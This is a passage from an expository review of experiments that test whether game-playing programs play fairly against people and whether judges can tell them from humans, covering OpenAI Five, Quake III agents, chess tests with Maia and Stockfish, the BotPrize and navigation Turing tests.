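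OpenAI banned items that control several units, which kept the same issue out of its Dota 2 matches. PC Gamer reports that the human players later heard the ban was meant to protect them, since the program might have controlled the extra units perfectly. But Berner and colleagues say they wanted to avoid the extra technical work.

DeepMind ran more careful tests with a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. In its Capture the Flag mode, two teams try to steal each other's flags, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained programs that received only the screen image and the game's points, and acted through a simulated game controller. The programs won more often than the 40 people who played in a tournament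 with them.

The programs' interface was closer to a person's than OpenAI Five's was, but they still differed greatly from people in aim and speed. They hit with 80 per cent of their tagging attempts, against 48 per cent for people. They took an average of 258 ms from an opponent's first appearance to an attempted tag, while people took 559 ms. These times include turning and aiming as well as reacting, but they show how much longer people can take to respond in a real game than the 250 ms of a laboratory test. People did better at long range, where they made about 17 per cent of their tags and the programs made only 0.5 per cent of theirs, probably because people saw a sharper image and had finer controls.

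Jaderberg and colleagues then made the programs' aim worse without retraining them, and had them play against the game's built-in bots. At roughly human accuracy, the programs won less often than before but still more often than people did. In another test, slowing the programs' successful tags to an average of up to 375 ms made no difference, and at 448 ms they still won 85 per cent of games. But people took 627 ms for a successful tag, so these results don't show how the programs would do at human speed.

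In a later experiment, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (*Capture the Flag*, 2019) trained new programs that received everything 267 ms late and tested them against people. The programs tagged about as many opponents as people did, which suggests that the delay had removed most of their advantage in combat. Strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games against them. This is good evidence that the programs did not win mainly through fast reactions, and it is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's observation about Dota 2.

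Jaderberg and colleagues also measured style. They cut games into two-second pieces, used software to sort them into 32 types of behaviour, such as defending the base or following a teammate, and compared how often people and programs did each. The programs behaved most like people after 200,000 games of training, when they had just overtaken the strong human players. They trained for about 450,000 games in all, and became less like people as they grew stronger. OpenAI Five, by its makers' account, moved closer to human play in some respects as it improved.

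### Could a match be completely fair?

Canaan and colleagues divide fairness into seven dimensions. The table applies each of them to OpenAI Five.

| Dimension | What would have to be equal | OpenAI Five and its human opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives, and its form | The program received thousands of exact values at once; people looked at a screen |
| Output | The available actions, and their speed and precision | The program gave direct commands; people used a mouse and keyboard |
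| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones | In mid-2018 the program played 180 years of games a day |
| Knowledge | Access to knowledge that others have compiled | The program had scripted purchases; people could study guides and past games |
| Compute | Computing power | No agreed measure exists for comparing a brain with computer chips |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, joy, fatigue and the like | Only the people had to cope with these |
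| Common sense | Relevant knowledge from outside the game | Only the people had it |

Canaan and colleagues argue that complete fairness on all seven would require a machine "essentially equivalent to a real, flesh-and-blood human". To equalise the input, for example, the program would have to play from the screen and share the limits of human eyes, which have a blind spot and see less detail at the edges. Common sense is harder still to equalise, because people learn from life outside games that coins are worth collecting and dragons are dangerous, and a machine would need something like a human upbringing to have the same background.

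If a fair match has to equalise all seven dimensions, the conclusion follows. But matches between people don't meet that standard. One player may have practised longer, know more openings or stay calmer, and spectators treat these differences as part of skill. Canaan and colleagues themselves observe that human competitions mostly regulate input and output, for instance through weight classes and bans on certain drugs. They also start from a looser idea of fairness, under which a contest is unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that shouldn't affect the game. By that standard, a program with a human-like view and human-like controls might compete fairly without being nearly human.

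A defender of the stricter standard could reply that people's practice times differ very little compared with the gap between any person and OpenAI Five, which gained 180 years of practice a day. That gap matters a great deal if the match is supposed to show how quickly people and programs learn. It may also matter for claims about human-level intelligence, which are the main concern of Canaan and colleagues. It matters much less for who plays Dota 2 better, since any player becomes good through practice.

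A comparison doesn't have to be completely fair to answer a narrower question. Researchers can test whether a program wins because of its reaction speed by slowing it down and seeing if it still wins, as Jaderberg and colleagues did. A similar test of OpenAI Five's broader view of the map would give each copy detailed information only about units inside a screen-sized window, which it would have to move around. Berner and colleagues did not believe that the broader view significantly biased the comparison with people, but they offered no such test.

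Limits like these would not necessarily make a program play like a human. A slower OpenAI Five with a narrower view might still move its heroes around constantly and spend its resources early.

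## Can players tell whether a board-game opponent is human?

Chess players can usually recognise an engine playing at full strength. But in the most careful blind test so far, they couldn't tell Maia, a program trained on human games, from a person of similar strength. Blind tests in board games are rare and small, and the opponents often differed in strength as well as style, so it is hard to know whether players were judging style or only strength.

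### An experiment with four opponents

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 chess players play eight games each and decide after every game whether the opponent was a human or an engine. Each player met four opponents twice:

- a person rated 1136 on Lichess's scale for blitz (fast chess), the same person throughout
- a version of Maia trained on games by people rated about 1100
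- the engine Stockfish at skill level 4 out of 20, where it occasionally plays a lower-ranked move
- Stockfish at full strength, with an estimated rating above 3600.

The 24 players had an average rating of 1564. They knew that their task was to tell whether the opponent was a human or an engine, not to win, and that the proportion of engines might vary.

The researchers removed two clues that might have made the task too easy. Strong engines sometimes find a difficult move in under a second, so the experimenter played every reply after about ten seconds, whether a human or an engine had chosen it. Games also began at move 10, from roughly equal positions with several reasonable moves. Koerts (2024) explains in a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess*, that strong engines follow textbook openings, while weak ones may play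 openings that no decent player would try.

The fixed delay also made the human opponent less natural, because people don't spend the same time on every move. The experiment therefore tested whether players could recognise a person from the moves alone.

| Opponent | "Human" verdicts, of 48 | Correct verdicts, of 48 | How human the moves seemed (1–7) | How strong the opponent seemed (1–7) | Points players scored, of 48 |
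|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 34 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 36 |
| Maia | 33 | 15 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 32.5 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 30 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 | 36 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 1 |

Players correctly judged whether their opponent was human in 115 of 192 games (60 per cent). They were right in 66 of 96 games (69 per cent) against the two versions of Stockfish, but in only 49 of 96 (51 per cent) against the person and Maia, which is about chance. They judged the person to be human in only one more game than they did Maia.

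Answering "engine" every time would have given 144 correct verdicts, because three of the four opponents were engines. The players didn't know this, and they answered "human" in about half the games. They also had little sense of when they were wrong. Their average confidence was about 5 out of 7 against every opponent, including Maia, which they misjudged two times in three. Koerts also tracked their eyes but found no significant difference between opponents in how long the players' gaze rested or how much their pupils widened after a move.

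The small gap between Maia and the person doesn't prove that players found them equally human. Koerts reports a p-value of 0.824, so if players treated the two alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 82 per cent of the time. But the same figures are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 17 percentage points in Maia's favour to 21 points in the person's. Only one person represented human players, and another amateur of the same strength might have seemed more or less human.

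### The same mistake, read two ways

Before the games, 23 of the 24 players said that people and engines play differently. Many expected to recognise an engine by odd moves, pointless sacrifices or very precise tactics. After 124 of the games, players wrote down what had revealed whether their opponent was a person or an engine. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o summarise these comments without telling it which opponent each one was about.

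Players who thought their opponent was human mostly cited mistakes, such as missed tactics, lost pieces and missed checkmates. But players who correctly recognized the weakened Stockfish as an engine also cited strange blunders and missed checkmates. Others saw the same engine miss a checkmate and judged it human because they thought a computer wouldn't do that. The human opponent's simple mistakes also made some players suspect an engine on a low setting.

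Eisma and colleagues conclude that players' verdicts depend partly on what they expect of machines. A player who believes that engines don't blunder will take a blunder as human error, while one who knows that programmers weaken engines may take it as a sign of a deliberately weakened engine. The summaries are rough evidence for this, since each reduces up to 24 comments to a single sentence, and players may have thought of their reasons after deciding.

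In an informal Chess.com test, *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, five people played anonymous five-minute games against other people and against the bot Maia, and were told only afterwards that one opponent had been a bot. Maia several times allowed checkmate in one move. One player took this as human, reasoning that even a weak bot would try to survive longer. Another noticed that the opponent had played a good tactic early on and then allowed an easy checkmate, and correctly guessed that it was a bot. The second player had better grounds, because a sudden change in quality is stronger evidence of a bot than a single mistake.

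The Chess.com players guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time. Two of every three opponents were human, so always guessing "human" would have scored about 67 per cent. Some of the players' best clues had nothing to do with which moves the bot chose. One player noticed that the bot didn't speed up when it was short of time, and another that it lost on time instead of resigning. The bot's failure to speed up was partly an accident, because the organiser was passing on the moves by hand and couldn't keep up.

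Players who tried Allie, the program from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, also mentioned timing. One praised it for resigning exactly when a human would. Another found it strange that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook when a person would have planned the capture in advance. The players knew they were facing a bot, so their comments can't show whether they would have detected it. But the comments suggest that Eisma and colleagues' ten-second rule removed useful evidence, and that Maia might have done worse in ordinary online games.

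### Did stronger players judge better?

Stronger players tended to take Maia for human more often. The correlation between a player's rating and "human" verdicts on Maia was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 24 players, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so this one may well be due to chance. Stronger players also tended to recognise full-strength Stockfish better, but that correlation was not significant either. Eisma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Maia deceived stronger players in particular, which their data don't establish.

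One suggested explanation is that stronger players were better at recognising human-like moves but didn't realise that an engine could make them. Another possibility is that stronger players found Maia weak and took weakness as a sign of a person. They did rate Maia as significantly weaker than other players did.

If stronger players were better at recognising human-like moves, or took weak play as a sign of a human, they should also have called the real person human more often. But they did so slightly less often (a correlation of −0.12), so chance explains the pattern at least as well.

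### Were players judging strength or style?

The table shows that the stronger an opponent was, the less often players called it human. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that players may have assumed that strong opponents were machines and weak ones were people, regardless of playing style.

If the players had ignored the moves and answered "human" after every win and "engine" after every loss, they would have given about 133 correct verdicts instead of 115, counting each draw as half a correct verdict. They clearly didn't follow this rule consistently, because they took full-strength Stockfish for a person in 12 games while scoring only one point against it.

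The difference in strength matters less when comparing Maia with the person. They were about equally strong, and players noticed no difference in strength, so any large gap between players' verdicts on the two would have had to come from style. There was almost no gap, which is reasonable evidence that Maia's moves contained no obvious sign of a machine, but players who were attending mainly to strength could have missed subtler signs.

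The comparison with the weakened Stockfish is less reliable. The researchers set it to be about as strong as the person, but it was much stronger, and players scored only 13.5 points out of 48 against it. They may have called it an engine because it kept beating them.

Some evidence suggests that style mattered too. Players thought aloud during the games, and Koerts used a language model to count their remarks about unexpected or illogical events. They made an average of 6.4 such remarks against the weakened Stockfish, compared with 3.7 against the person, 3.9 against Maia and 4.0 against full-strength Stockfish. Strength alone can't explain this, because full-strength Stockfish drew about as many remarks as the person did. Players also found the moves of the two Stockfish versions about equally inhuman, even though one was far stronger. They probably used both strength and style to judge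 whether an opponent was human, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### A test that would separate them

A better experiment would vary the opponent's strength and type independently. Judges rated about 1500 could play people, an imitation program and a weakened engine, each at ratings of 1200, 1500 and 1800. If the judges mistook 1800-rated people for engines more often than they did 1200-rated people, they would be using strength as a clue. If they identified the 1500-rated engine as an engine more often than they mistook 1500-rated people for one, they would be responding to style.

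Half the games should be against people, and several people should play at each level so that one person's habits don't decide the result. Researchers would also need roughly 350 games against each opponent, about seven times as many as Eisma and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in "human" verdicts from 70 to 60 per cent.

The researchers would also have to measure each program's strength under the conditions of the test. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, found that newer versions of Maia and Allie predict human moves well but play at a different strength from the one they are set to. Maia-3, for example, plays too strongly at low ratings. Marcus makes a competing program and so has an interest in the comparison, but the problem is plausible, because a program that predicts almost every move correctly can still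 lose most of its games if it makes a bizarre blunder one move in twenty.

*CogniPlay* (2025) proposes having people rate specific qualities of a program's play against a human baseline instead of giving a single verdict. The ratings could show, for instance, that judges found a program's tactics human but its planning strange. Ratings of tactics might still depend on the program's strength, so the opponents would have to be equally strong here too.

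Turing's 1948 chess test already came close to matching the players' strength, since it set a "not very bad" machine against rather poor humans. In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) argue that choosing poor players also made the human more like the machine. They cite research in which weaker players relied more on working through possible moves, while stronger players relied more on recognising familiar positions. If they are right, a machine that searches through moves might be harder to tell from beginners than from masters, even when it is as strong as the humans in each group.

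Matching cannot work for superhuman play, because no person is strong enough to serve as the comparison. Eisma and colleagues give the example of a world champion who loses to an unknown opponent. The champion could conclude that the opponent was probably a machine without examining its style. Plaat points out that a chess program might therefore do well to make deliberate mistakes in a Turing test.

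No blind test comparing current programs with people at a board game appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Visitors to Maia Chess, the Maia project's website, can play Bot-or-Not, in which they study a game and guess which player was the bot. In Poznań University of Technology's *Chess Move Challenge*, visitors see a single move and judge whether a person or a program made it. Neither project seems to have published results. Judges of recorded play have the advantage of not having just won or lost against the player they are judging, but they can't set traps to see how that player responds.

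### Does a program have to make human mistakes?

Eisma and colleagues conclude that a Turing test in chess essentially tests whether a program can make suboptimal moves like those people make, and does not necessarily test intelligence. The point about intelligence is convincing, because players called full-strength Stockfish human least often although it was by far the best player in the experiment.

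The evidence for the first part of the conclusion is weaker. Maia and the weakened Stockfish both made mistakes, and players accepted Maia as human far more often, as the conclusion predicts. But Maia was also a much weaker player, so the kind of mistake may not explain the difference.

How many mistakes a program must make to seem human also depends on which players it imitates. It has to make many to pass as a player rated 1136, but a program imitating a grandmaster would mainly have to pick the moves that grandmasters prefer from among several good ones.

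A small study of Othello, a board game in which players surround and flip each other's discs, raises the question of whether mistakes have to be human-like to make a player seem human. The program Olivaw learned Othello through self-play. Some leading players, including former world champions, said that its play seemed human. *Errare humanum est?* (2022), whose title is Latin for "Is it human to err?", describes a pilot study in which participants watched recorded games and judged whether the players were human. They mostly took Olivaw for a person. Some said they saw poor moves, and therefore losing, as a sign of a human.

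Olivaw learned through self-play, so it didn't copy its poor moves from people. Self-play may have produced mistakes that resemble human ones. But the participants may also have accepted almost any poor move as human, as some of the chess players did when the weakened Stockfish missed a checkmate. If so, a program could pass as human by playing badly enough, at least with judges who expect machines to play well. An exploratory pilot can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't separate the effect of playing strength from that of playing style, because some participants treated losing itself as evidence.

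### The 1980 test on Helmut Pfleger

Judges' expectations of machines mattered just as much in an earlier test, when chess computers were still weaker than grandmasters. In August 1980, the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger played many opponents at once in an exhibition in Hamburg. One opponent was secretly getting moves from Belle, a chess computer built by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories.

*A history of cheating in chess (2)* (Friedel, 2011) describes how Friedel and Thompson arranged this for a television documentary. Friedel watched the board through binoculars and phoned Pfleger's moves to Thompson in New Jersey. He then radioed Belle's replies to a colleague at the board, who had a receiver hidden under his hair. Pfleger was winning all his games, but in this one he missed a clear win at move 49 and lost. When the film-makers asked whether he had noticed anything unusual, he said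 he had not.

This shows that a machine could go unnoticed, but a grandmaster who was looking for one might have spotted it. Pfleger had no warning and had to divide his attention among many boards. He also had little reason to suspect a computer. According to ChessBase, home chess computers at the time played at a weak amateur level at best, and even the large experimental programs posed no threat to masters.

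Friedel then ran a fairer test, sending five games from the exhibition to experts around the world and asking them to identify the computer's. Most of the chess experts guessed wrong, while most of the computer experts got it right. Friedel gives no numbers, but someone guessing at random among five games would be wrong 80 per cent of the time, so the chess experts may have done no better than chance. The computer experts' success suggests that knowing how machines play helped more than being good at chess. Turing seems to have anticipated this. Temtsin and Bartneck note that he later specified that the jury in his test should not be expert about machines.

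Garry Kasparov, then 17, was an exception among the chess experts. He read all five games from the printout at once and picked out Belle's. He explained that the other four contained short-term tactical errors that a computer would never make. This was a good clue in 1980, but it would fail against Maia, which imitates such errors.

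## Can people tell human players from bots in video games?

People can usually tell human players from bots, but bots have passed tests in two video games after their developers worked out which behaviors had exposed earlier bots. Judges have more evidence in a video game than in chess because players have to steer, aim, chase and flee as well as choose a plan. Bots have often failed at things people find easy, such as walking around a box.

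### The BotPrize

The best-known test is the BotPrize, a contest Hingston founded in 2008. It used Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game in which players hunt each other around a map and return seconds after dying. In each ten-minute game, a judge fought one bot and one person, then rated each on a five-point scale from unconvincing bot to human. To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges.

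Hingston set the pass mark at 80 per cent because judges rated the two opponents separately and could call both human, so a person could in principle convince every judge. If judges had to pick one of the two as the human, a person playing against another person could expect to be picked only half the time.

None of the five bots passed. Two of them convinced two judges each that they were human, a third convinced one, and every person had a higher average rating than every bot. Two of the five people also fell short of the pass mark. Winning was a poor indicator of how human a player seemed, since the bot that killed the most opponents ranked eighth out of ten for human-likeness.

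Some of the clues in the judges' notes were reliable. Players who got stuck, lacked an ordinary behaviour such as dodging, or showed little aggression always turned out to be bots. Those who adapted to their opponent were almost always people. One judge moved around the map in a way that shook off the bots, while people worked out what was happening and countered it. Judges did worse when they relied on how skilled or predictable a player seemed. One mistook a person for a bot partly because the player "ran in perfect circles around me".

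The contest took a lot of work to run, so *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) made judging part of the game. Every player received a special gun with one setting for bots and another for people. A correct shot killed the target and earned ten points, compared with one point for an ordinary kill. A wrong shot killed the shooter, who lost ten points. The gun worked only once on each opponent, so players couldn't guess again after seeing the result. A bot's score was now the percentage of judgments that it was human, and it needed more than 50 per cent to win the main prize.

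### How two bots passed in 2012

In 2010, every bot scored below the least convincing human player. New Atlas' *More human than human* reports that in 2012, MirrorBot scored 52.2 per cent and UT^2 scored 51.9 per cent, while the four human players averaged 41.4 per cent.

The computer scientist Mihai Polceanu built MirrorBot to copy the player in front of it. It copied only opponents who seemed harmless, for instance because they weren't shooting. The bot recorded their aim, steps, jumps, crouches and choice of weapon, and replayed them shortly afterwards with the directions reversed. If the opponent stepped forward, MirrorBot stepped back, which kept the distance between them constant.

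*MirrorBot* argues that this copying made the bot seem more human. This is plausible because movements copied from a person are human movements, and a player who responds to every step seems to be paying attention. An opponent who comes close without shooting may also be a judge trying to decide whether the bot is human, so MirrorBot would have done much of its copying while it was being judged. But we can't tell from the contest score how much the copying contributed, because the bot had other behaviours too.

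UT^2, a bot from the University of Texas at Austin, replayed human movement that its developers had recorded in advance. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe the method in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*. When the bot was stuck or exploring, it searched a database of paths that people had taken through each map and followed one that began near its position. If the path ran out or the replay failed, it chose another, and if it had none, it used an ordinary route-finding method. The recordings reduced the time the bot spent stuck, which had been one of the most reliable signs of a bot.

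The developers removed the parts of the recordings in which opponents were present, so UT^2 learned to fight through simulated evolution instead. The developers tested many neural networks, kept those that dealt more damage, took less and hit fewer walls, and made altered copies of them for the next round. This process alone would have produced perfect aim, so they made the bot's shots less accurate when it was moving fast or far from its target. They also had it pretend to use the judging gun and made it hold grudges. Schrum said in UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* that people will chase an enemy they resent even when it does them no good.

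### What it means for a bot to outscore people

MirrorBot received 12 "human" verdicts out of 23 and UT^2 received 14 out of 27, so one fewer would have put either bot below 50 per cent. With so few judgments, each bot's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 per cent. Risto Miikkulainen, one of UT^2's developers, said the result was "not a fluke". There is good evidence that the two bots were better than their rivals, since the next best scored 36 per cent, but not that either would stay above 50 per cent in a longer contest.

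A bigger problem is that the judges called the human players human only 41 per cent of the time. Two of the four players scored above 50 per cent, with a best of 53.3, so the other two must have averaged only about 31. Gizmodo argued that people should have scored 100 per cent and that the judges had utterly failed to recognise them. The criticism is basically right, although the 2008 results show that no realistic test would give 100 per cent.

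The 50 per cent pass mark makes sense only when judges must choose between a person and a bot. In the 2012 contest, judges still gave a separate verdict on each player, so the score depended partly on how willing they were to call anyone human. A bot that played exactly like the average person in the contest would have scored about 41 per cent and missed the prize.

Judges in other tests have leaned towards "human" verdicts instead. In an earlier experiment that Hingston describes, eight judges watched recordings of the shooting game Quake. They correctly identified people in 16 of 18 judgments but bots in only 27 of 48. The bots therefore received "human" verdicts 44 per cent of the time, more than the people did in the 2012 BotPrize. But the people in the Quake recordings received them 89 per cent of the time, so the judges could clearly tell the two groups apart. The gap between people's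 and bots' scores is therefore a much better measure of whether judges can distinguish them than either score alone.

A bot can outscore people if it fits the judges' idea of a person better than real people do. UT^2 could consistently go after particular opponents as if it held a grudge, while a real player might be cautious, distracted or unusually good. The judging gun may also have made people look less human, because using it safely gave them a reason to stop fighting and study their opponents. Judges in the earlier contests had taken standing around as a sign of a bot.

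The contest returned in 2014 with a second method of judging. Conscious Entities' *The bots are back in town* (2014) reports that players would again judge opponents during the game, while other judges would watch selected videos. MirrorBot won again, according to TechRaptor. This suggests that it was better than the other bots, but does not show that people couldn't recognise it.

### The Navigation Turing Test

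Shooting games involve so many behaviours that it is hard to tell which ones reveal a bot. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested a single skill, finding the way to a target on a large map in a commercial combat game. Judges watched two videos side by side, both showing a character heading for the same target, and decided which was more likely to show a human player.

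Two programs took part, both trained by trial and error with a reward for approaching the target and a small penalty for every step. The "symbolic" program received a few numbers, including its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" program also received a coarse image of the distances to nearby surfaces. The researchers expected this image to make it more human-like because people navigate by sight.

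Sixty judges, 30 for each program, each saw six pairs that included a person. They correctly picked the person 84 per cent of the time against the hybrid program and 77 per cent against the symbolic one. Each judge also compared the two programs in four pairs. The judges chose the hybrid program as more human-like 78 per cent of the time in one group and 62 per cent in the other.

Judges found the hybrid program slightly easier to tell from a person, though it should have been harder if the program was more human-like. The difference was barely significant and came from comparing different groups of judges, so it may be due to chance. Devlin and colleagues suggest that people's judgments may depend on what else they have just watched. If so, a program's human-likeness score depends partly on which other programs the judges see.

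### A program that passed

*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports on a program that judges could not reliably tell from a human player, and studies hundreds of their judgments. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) gives a full account of what appears to be the same program.

The researchers watched the two earlier programs and saw that both swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They then trained a new version of the hybrid program that lost reward for each of these faults. They also gave it smaller and more varied turning angles, since the earlier programs could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees at a time. The new program did not learn from human recordings.

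The researchers recruited judges online and showed each of them six pairs of videos. Fifty judges assessed each of the earlier programs, and the median judge identified the person in 83 per cent of pairs. Ninety-two judges assessed the new program, and the median fell to 50 per cent. All three programs reached the target about equally quickly, so skill at the task does not explain the difference. But the researchers changed the rewards and the turning angles together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

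When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to know where it was going. They generally took smooth, purposeful movement as human. But judges who did badly were more likely to take smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to move perfectly. One judge took a brief bump into a wall as human, reasoning that people look away from the screen. Similar assumptions divided the chess players who disagreed about whether a blunder was human.

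Judges disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. Milani and colleagues asked which character moved more like a human would "in the real world", because they wanted convincing characters rather than programs that pass for players. Some judges took this literally, and one objected that a real person who jumped from such a height would be badly hurt. Others looked for the habits of someone holding a controller or mouse, so they would see a dodging sidestep as human even though it would look odd in real life. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 clearly concerned video-game players, 2 concerned people in real life, and the other 40 could have meant either.

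### Replacing the judges with software

Human judges are slow and expensive, and a developer may want to test hundreds of versions of a program. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained six automated judges to label a recording as human or machine. The automated judges learned from the true identity of the player in each recording, and the researchers saved people's verdicts for the final test. Some judges received video, while others received only the character's position at each moment.

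On new recordings, the automated judges were right 58 to 85 per cent of the time. The two most accurate used only positions, even though people had judged from video. The video-based judges probably learned details of the 100 human training recordings that did not apply to new players.

The best automated judges agreed well with people on whether a recording showed a person or a program. In every pair that included a person, most human judges had chosen correctly, so an automated judge that identified the players correctly also agreed with the majority. But when both recordings came from programs, all six automated judges predicted poorly which one people would find more human-like. Some tended to rank the two recordings in the opposite order from people.

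An automated judge trained only to separate people from programs is not trained to compare how human-like two programs are. It could recognise every program from one harmless peculiarity, such as a fixed turning angle, that people never notice. This is a serious limitation, because developers most need to know whether a new version is more human-like than the last. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding a program directly for being classified as human, since it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without becoming more human-like.

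### How the design affects the result

The tests differ in so many ways that a pass in one can't stand in for a pass in another.

| Test | Judge's position | What the judge compared | Time to judge | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotPrize, 2008–2009 | Opponent | A person and a bot, rated separately | 10 minutes | "Human" from four of five judges |
| BotPrize, 2012 | Opponent | Several players, judged separately | Until the judge chose to fire | "Human" in more than half of judgments |
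| Devlin and colleagues | Spectator | Two videos side by side | Short videos, usually under a minute | No fixed criterion |
| Milani and colleagues | Spectator | Two videos side by side | Short videos, about 8 or 15 seconds on average for the earlier programs | Median accuracy not significantly different from 50 per cent |

A judge who plays against a bot can set traps, as the 2008 judge did by moving in a way that bots couldn't follow. Spectators can't intervene, but they can replay the recording and give it their full attention. Togelius and colleagues argue that spectators are often the better judges for games. Milani and colleagues cite evidence that people who play and judge at once tend to neglect one of the two, which may help to explain the low scores that human players received in 2012. However, Milani and colleagues' own navigation program has never faced a judge who could step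 into its path. A bot is harder to pass off as human when the judge is playing and has time to experiment, but a distracted player may notice less than a spectator.

When judges see two players side by side and must choose the more human one, it no longer matters whether they are too ready or too reluctant to say "human". Small differences are also easier to see. But this method measures only which player seems more human, so the results don't show whether a judge found both robotic.

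Milani and colleagues found no relationship between judges' accuracy and their familiarity with action games or with the game in the study. They suggest this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more in a full game with fighting and tactics. Most of the 2008 BotPrize judges were skilled players, and several knew about AI, but five judges were too few to measure how much this helped.

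Judges also need enough time, because a video of a few seconds can show a jerky turn but not whether a player learns from mistakes or keeps repeating a failed plan. In the 2023 study, the symbolic program's videos averaged 8.3 seconds and the hybrid program's averaged 15.3, and judges felt less certain about the shorter ones. Their median accuracy was the same for both, so the shorter videos seem to have affected confidence more than accuracy.

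### Why a pass does not prove that there is no difference

Milani and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median judge's accuracy, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. A program passed if the range included 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. This criterion is clearer than earlier ones, but it makes a small study easier to pass than a large one, because having fewer judges widens the range and makes it more likely to include 50 per cent.

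The researchers had more judges for the new program than for the earlier ones, so a shortage of judges does not explain their result. When they repeated the calculation with 50 randomly chosen judges, the program passed every time. But in those smaller samples, the range for judges' accuracy averaged 44 to 63 per cent, so a typical judge could still do noticeably better than chance.

The median can hide a small difference even in a large sample. Each judge saw six pairs, so scores could only be whole numbers from zero to six. If every judge had a 55 per cent chance of being right about each pair, the median judge would most likely still get three out of six, and the program would pass. The middle half of the judges scored between 33 and 67 per cent, which is what either guessing or a 55 per cent chance would produce.

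To show that a program is practically indistinguishable from a person, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the judges' accuracy falls within that margin. If they chose five percentage points either side of 50 per cent, they would need roughly 400 independent judgments, even if the observed accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. The 92 judges gave 552 judgments, but these weren't independent, because everyone saw the same six pairs. Adding judges would make the result for those six pairs more certain, but it wouldn't show how the program would do in other pairs.

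The results are good evidence that the new program was much harder to recognise than the two earlier ones. Correct answers fell from five in six to three in six, which is a large drop, and the same kind of judges saw all three programs. The results are weaker evidence that nobody could learn to recognise the new program, because the judges never found out which videos showed people and so had no chance to improve with practice.

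### Does winning more make a bot seem more human?

In the chess experiment, the stronger an opponent was, the less often players called it human. A study of the strategy game StarCraft suggests that this pattern depends on how good machines are at the game. For *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), 45 people played 270 matches against 18 leading bots from competitions held between 2011 and 2015. After each match, the player rated the bot from 1 to 5 on human-likeness, decision-making, overall performance and four other qualities.

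The researchers ran a new tournament of 9,450 matches among 15 of the bots and found almost no correlation (0.05) between a bot's win rate and people's rating of its performance. Newer bots generally beat older ones, but people didn't rate them any higher. People rated the three versions of a bot called Skynet highly, but the versions that played in the tournament did poorly.

People's ratings of human-likeness, however, closely followed their ratings of a bot's decisions and overall performance, with correlations of about 0.9. People thought StarCraft bots that played well were more human, the opposite of the chess result. This is probably because people won 88 per cent of the StarCraft matches, so good decisions looked human, whereas mistakes look human in games where machines are better than people, such as chess.

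The players' comments support this. Experts complained that bots scouted the enemy's army and then kept to their original plan, or gave up an important position to avoid minor losses. Such bots could still beat other bots that didn't exploit these faults, which would explain why tournament results were a poor guide to people's judgments.

The players knew that all their opponents were bots, so the study was not a Turing test. They may also have formed a general impression of each bot and given it similar marks for everything, which would make human-likeness and performance look more closely related than they are. The tournament measured success against other bots, so the results don't show how people's ratings would relate to success against people.

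### Newer game-playing programs

Blind ratings of newer programs are scarce. In *Digital Player*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a language-model program to play Unciv, a strategy game in which players lead rival civilisations and can negotiate in writing. Their software lets players rate how human the program seems, and a hundred people took part in an internal trial. But the published experiments used no human evaluators and compared programs only by their results in the game. To reduce bias in later ratings, the researchers plan to disguise the programs as human players, including in their usernames.

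Developers have also begun to train programs on large collections of gameplay video, which could teach them human habits of movement and timing without anyone listing those habits first. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which judges compared such a program with people without being told which was which.

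## How closely can a program imitate human moves, and does that cost strength?

The best imitation program matches the human move in 57 per cent of positions on the test that recent chess studies share. Programs that only imitate are weaker than the strongest people they learn from. Adding a small amount of search closes much of that gap and also makes predictions of strong players' moves more accurate. Greater strength makes a program less human-like only when the program gives too little weight to what people would play.

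### How Maia learns from human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia on the same kind of network as AlphaZero but trained it to predict the moves people play, whereas AlphaZero's policy learns to predict the moves its own search will favour. For each position from a human game, training raises the probability the network assigns to the move the person played. Few positions after the opening ever occur twice, so the network can't look up what people did and has to learn what they tend to do in similar positions, such as recapturing a piece at once or overlooking a distant bishop.

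Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million Lichess games. To choose a move, Maia runs one network once, without search, and plays the most probable move.

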